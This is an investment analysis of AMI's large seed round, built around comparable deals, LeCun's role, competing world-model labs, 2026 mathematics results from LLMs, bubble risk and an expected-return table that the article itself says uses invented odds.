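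If AMI sold for the same price as World Labs, its seed investors would get 1.8 times their money, provided the company had sold no more shares. If later rounds had halved their stake, they would get only 0.9 times their money, unless a liquidation preference made up the difference. Such a sale would be a respectable result, but far below the tenfold return.

A failed lab would sell for much less. In 2024 AMD agreed to pay about $665 million in cash for Silo AI, known for building customised AI models for other companies (NAND Research's *Research Note*). Silo had more than 300 AI experts, according to The FPS Review's *AI Is Our Number One Strategic Priority*, so the price was about $2.2 million per expert. At that rate, a team of 100 at AMI would sell for about $220 million, or a fifth of what the seed investors paid.

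Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection AI, an American chatbot company, is a closer comparison for a lab in trouble. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion the year before at a valuation of about $4 billion. A $650 million payment would cover 63% of AMI's seed round, so a similar deal could reduce investors' losses if AMI failed, but it wouldn't make the investment a good one.

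### How costly is the wait for a product?

Patience worried most about the gap between a research-first lab and investors who have just paid a billion dollars. He wrote that labs on this scale had generally needed either a rich patron, as DeepMind found in Google, or a clear path to revenue. He also doubted that robotics, wearables or industrial control could quickly adopt a general world-model service.

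LeBrun answers that AMI never promised quick sales. It also has enough cash to wait, and its research has continued. In October, five researchers who listed AMI as their affiliation published H-JEPA, a planning method that raised success in a simulated maze from 18% to 73%, according to The French Tech Journal. RoboJEPA, a project that appeared the same week, reported better planning as its models used more computing power. If that result holds up, it strengthens the case for spending a large sum on JEPA.

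This rebuts the charge that AMI misled anyone, but waiting is still costly for investors. If an investor wants 15% a year, a company that would have to be worth $91 billion after seven years would have to be worth $104 billion after eight.

### How much depends on LeCun?

In June, LeCun called Elon Musk's xAI "kind of a failure, frankly" because its founding team had left (TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"*). By his standard, losing its founders would seriously damage AMI, whose investors paid mostly for people.

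Besides his work at AMI, LeCun still teaches and supervises researchers at New York University, according to Built In. On 10 July a new investment firm, Extelligence Invest, named him as one of two non-managing partners. Within about eight hours he withdrew and the fund collapsed over undisclosed "exclusive relationships" with other funds, according to Dina (2026), in *Yann LeCun's VC fund Extelligence collapses in hours*.

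Less than four weeks later, LeCun joined another fund, 224 Ventures. Shaun Johnson runs the fund, which invests $1 million to $5 million at a time and doesn't lead rounds (Stanciuc (2026), in *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M*). LeCun's role probably takes little time. These ventures are evidence that he divides his attention between AMI and other work, but not that he is neglecting the company.

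The best reply is that LeBrun runs AMI. According to his profile on the website Aleph, he built VirtuOz, which the software company Nuance bought, and Wit.ai, which Facebook bought. He then led engineering at Meta's research lab for four years. He has a good record of starting and selling companies, although both made language software and neither had to sell to factories.

LeBrun could keep the company running without LeCun, but he would find it harder to raise the next round. Thinking Machines attracted investors at a much higher valuation after losing a third of its team, but Mira Murati, its best-known founder, had stayed. LeCun's departure would be a different problem for AMI's investors, several of whom invested partly because they knew him.

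### Well-funded rivals

Other companies also offer investors an alternative to LLMs. In June 2026 Odyssey raised $310 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion to work on world models (Dotson, 2026, *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*). AMI's post-money valuation was about three times as high. Another world-model company, General Intuition, raised $220 million, according to The French Tech Journal, and Emulate was seeking up to $700 million in September. World Labs will soon have funding from a chipmaker.

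AMI's defenders answer that most of these companies generate images or 3D scenes, while AMI's models are for choosing actions. Gamble also noted that the companies differ in what their models predict. The distinction is real, but it protects AMI only as long as others don't copy it. LeCun has published the main ideas behind JEPA, and Google or Nvidia could put far more computing power into them than AMI can. Patience warned that AMI's approach would stop being distinctive if the large LLM companies sped up their own work on world models.

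### Are language models a dead end?

AMI told investors in its pitch deck that LLMs were "fundamentally limited". Results in mathematics since then have made the broad version of that claim much harder to defend.

In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One solution gave the first example of a non-sofic group, settling one of the most important open questions in group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) called the results "extraordinarily impressive" and said he had not necessarily expected to see another of the problems solved in his lifetime. He thought LLMs did not yet surpass all humans in every part of mathematics, but expected their abilities to keep changing rapidly.

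On 8 September OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The agents showed that the standard equations of fluid flow can "blow up", meaning the speeds they describe become infinite.

AMI had acknowledged in its deck that existing AI could reason about well-defined problems such as mathematics, so these results don't directly contradict the deck. But LeCun also argues that LLMs don't plan ahead, and it is hard to see how a system could solve problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades without something that works like planning.

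LeCun and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and another prominent critic of LLMs, have defended their criticism by saying it was about a "pure LLM", according to The French Tech Journal. Current systems add other components, such as further training by trial and error, software tools and teams of agents. That distinction may make their scientific claim defensible, but it doesn't help AMI's investors much, because AMI has to compete with the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic actually sell, whatever they are called.

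LeCun's stronger answer is that the physical world is a different problem. He said at RAISE that LLMs can pass the bar exam and write code, but are "completely useless, essentially" with signals such as video or industrial sensor data. As evidence, he cited the lack of household robots and fully self-driving cars. Scientific American linked AI companies' interest in mathematics to the subject's objectivity, which supports part of his case. A computer can check every step of a proof, so a model can learn from millions of attempts, while running that many with a robot would be expensive.

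The Navier–Stokes result, a proof about the equations of fluid flow, shows the difference. An engineer couldn't use it to tell whether a particular pump is about to fail. That requires a model that can interpret the pump's noisy readings.

Still, "completely useless" goes too far. V-JEPA 2 itself relied on a language model to answer questions about videos. Physical Intelligence, a robotics start-up that Patience listed among those working on similar problems, has built robot controllers on top of models first trained on images and text. These systems are far from perfect, but they suggest that language training can help robots.

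LeCun's other evidence is suggestive at best. He argues that a child's visual cortex receives about 10¹⁴ bytes in four years (1.7 megabytes a second over about 16,000 waking hours), as much data as all the public text on the internet. But most of what a child sees hardly changes from one moment to the next, so counting bytes exaggerates how much there is to learn. According to *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM ne* (Cadot, 2026), LeCun and Randall Balestriero claim in a study posted in October that a small model with the right data represents the world better than an LLM 660 times its size. A better representation is useful to AMI only if it leads to better decisions in a factory or a robot.

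Some LLM researchers share his doubts. Louis Castricato had studied the technology for more than seven years when he began to feel he was reaching a dead end, according to AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). But that was in June, before the summer's results in mathematics.

The 2026 results weaken the case for AMI's price that rests on the hope that it will build general intelligence after LLMs fail. They do less harm to its plan to sell software for factories and robots. A newer risk is that AI that can solve famous open problems may soon be able to help design world models, and OpenAI could then catch up with AMI even if it never believed in AMI's approach. AMI can use the same AI in its own research, but so can every rival.

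### Was the price part of a bubble?

There are good reasons to suspect a bubble. AlleyWatch's *The 19 Largest Global Startup Funding Rounds of July 2026* (2026) lists rounds of $300 million to $2.8 billion, dominated by AI companies. Flapping Airplanes' valuation quadrupled in nine months, although the company had no product. TechSpot reported in June that LeCun himself thought the AI industry might be heading for a reset.

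Patience took a kinder view of AMI's round, calling it "a carefully constructed syndicate, not a momentum-driven pile-on". The range of investors and AMI's nearly unchanged valuation support that view, but a carefully chosen group can still overpay if rival deals are overpriced. Large rounds don't prove there is a bubble, because some of these companies may earn enough to justify the money they raised.

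A reset in valuations would hurt AMI's investors even if the research succeeded. If buyers in 2033 paid half as much for the same business, a result that would have returned ten times their money would return five times instead. The chance of success needed to break even would double from 10% to 20%. AMI's cash would partly protect it, since it could wait a while before selling shares at a lower price. Patience predicts that the terms of AMI's next round, the Series A, will be the first real market test of whether the company's research has commercial value.

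### What odds would justify the price?

The calculation so far has mostly counted any return below tenfold as a total loss, which is too harsh. The table below adds two outcomes in between. Its probabilities are invented, and it assumes that later rounds have halved the seed investors' stake and that they receive all their proceeds after seven years.

| Outcome for AMI | Return | Chance | Contribution to the average |
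|---|---|---|---|
| Worth $91 billion | 10 times | 10% | 1.0 |
| Worth $27 billion | 3 times | 20% | 0.6 |
| Sale that repays the seed investors | 1 time | 30% | 0.3 |
| Failure with nothing left | 0 | 40% | 0 |

On average, investors would get 1.9 times their money, or just under 10% a year, which is a poor return for such a risky investment. For them to earn 15% a year, the chance of the best outcome would have to be about 18%, and the chance of total failure would have to fall to 32%.

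Nearly one chance in five of building a $91 billion company is optimistic for a lab whose best public results are some success in simulations and a robot arm that moves cups and boxes, although the investors may have seen more in private. The price is easier to defend for Nvidia or Toyota, which could profit from AMI's technology in their own businesses, than for a venture fund that can gain only from the shares.
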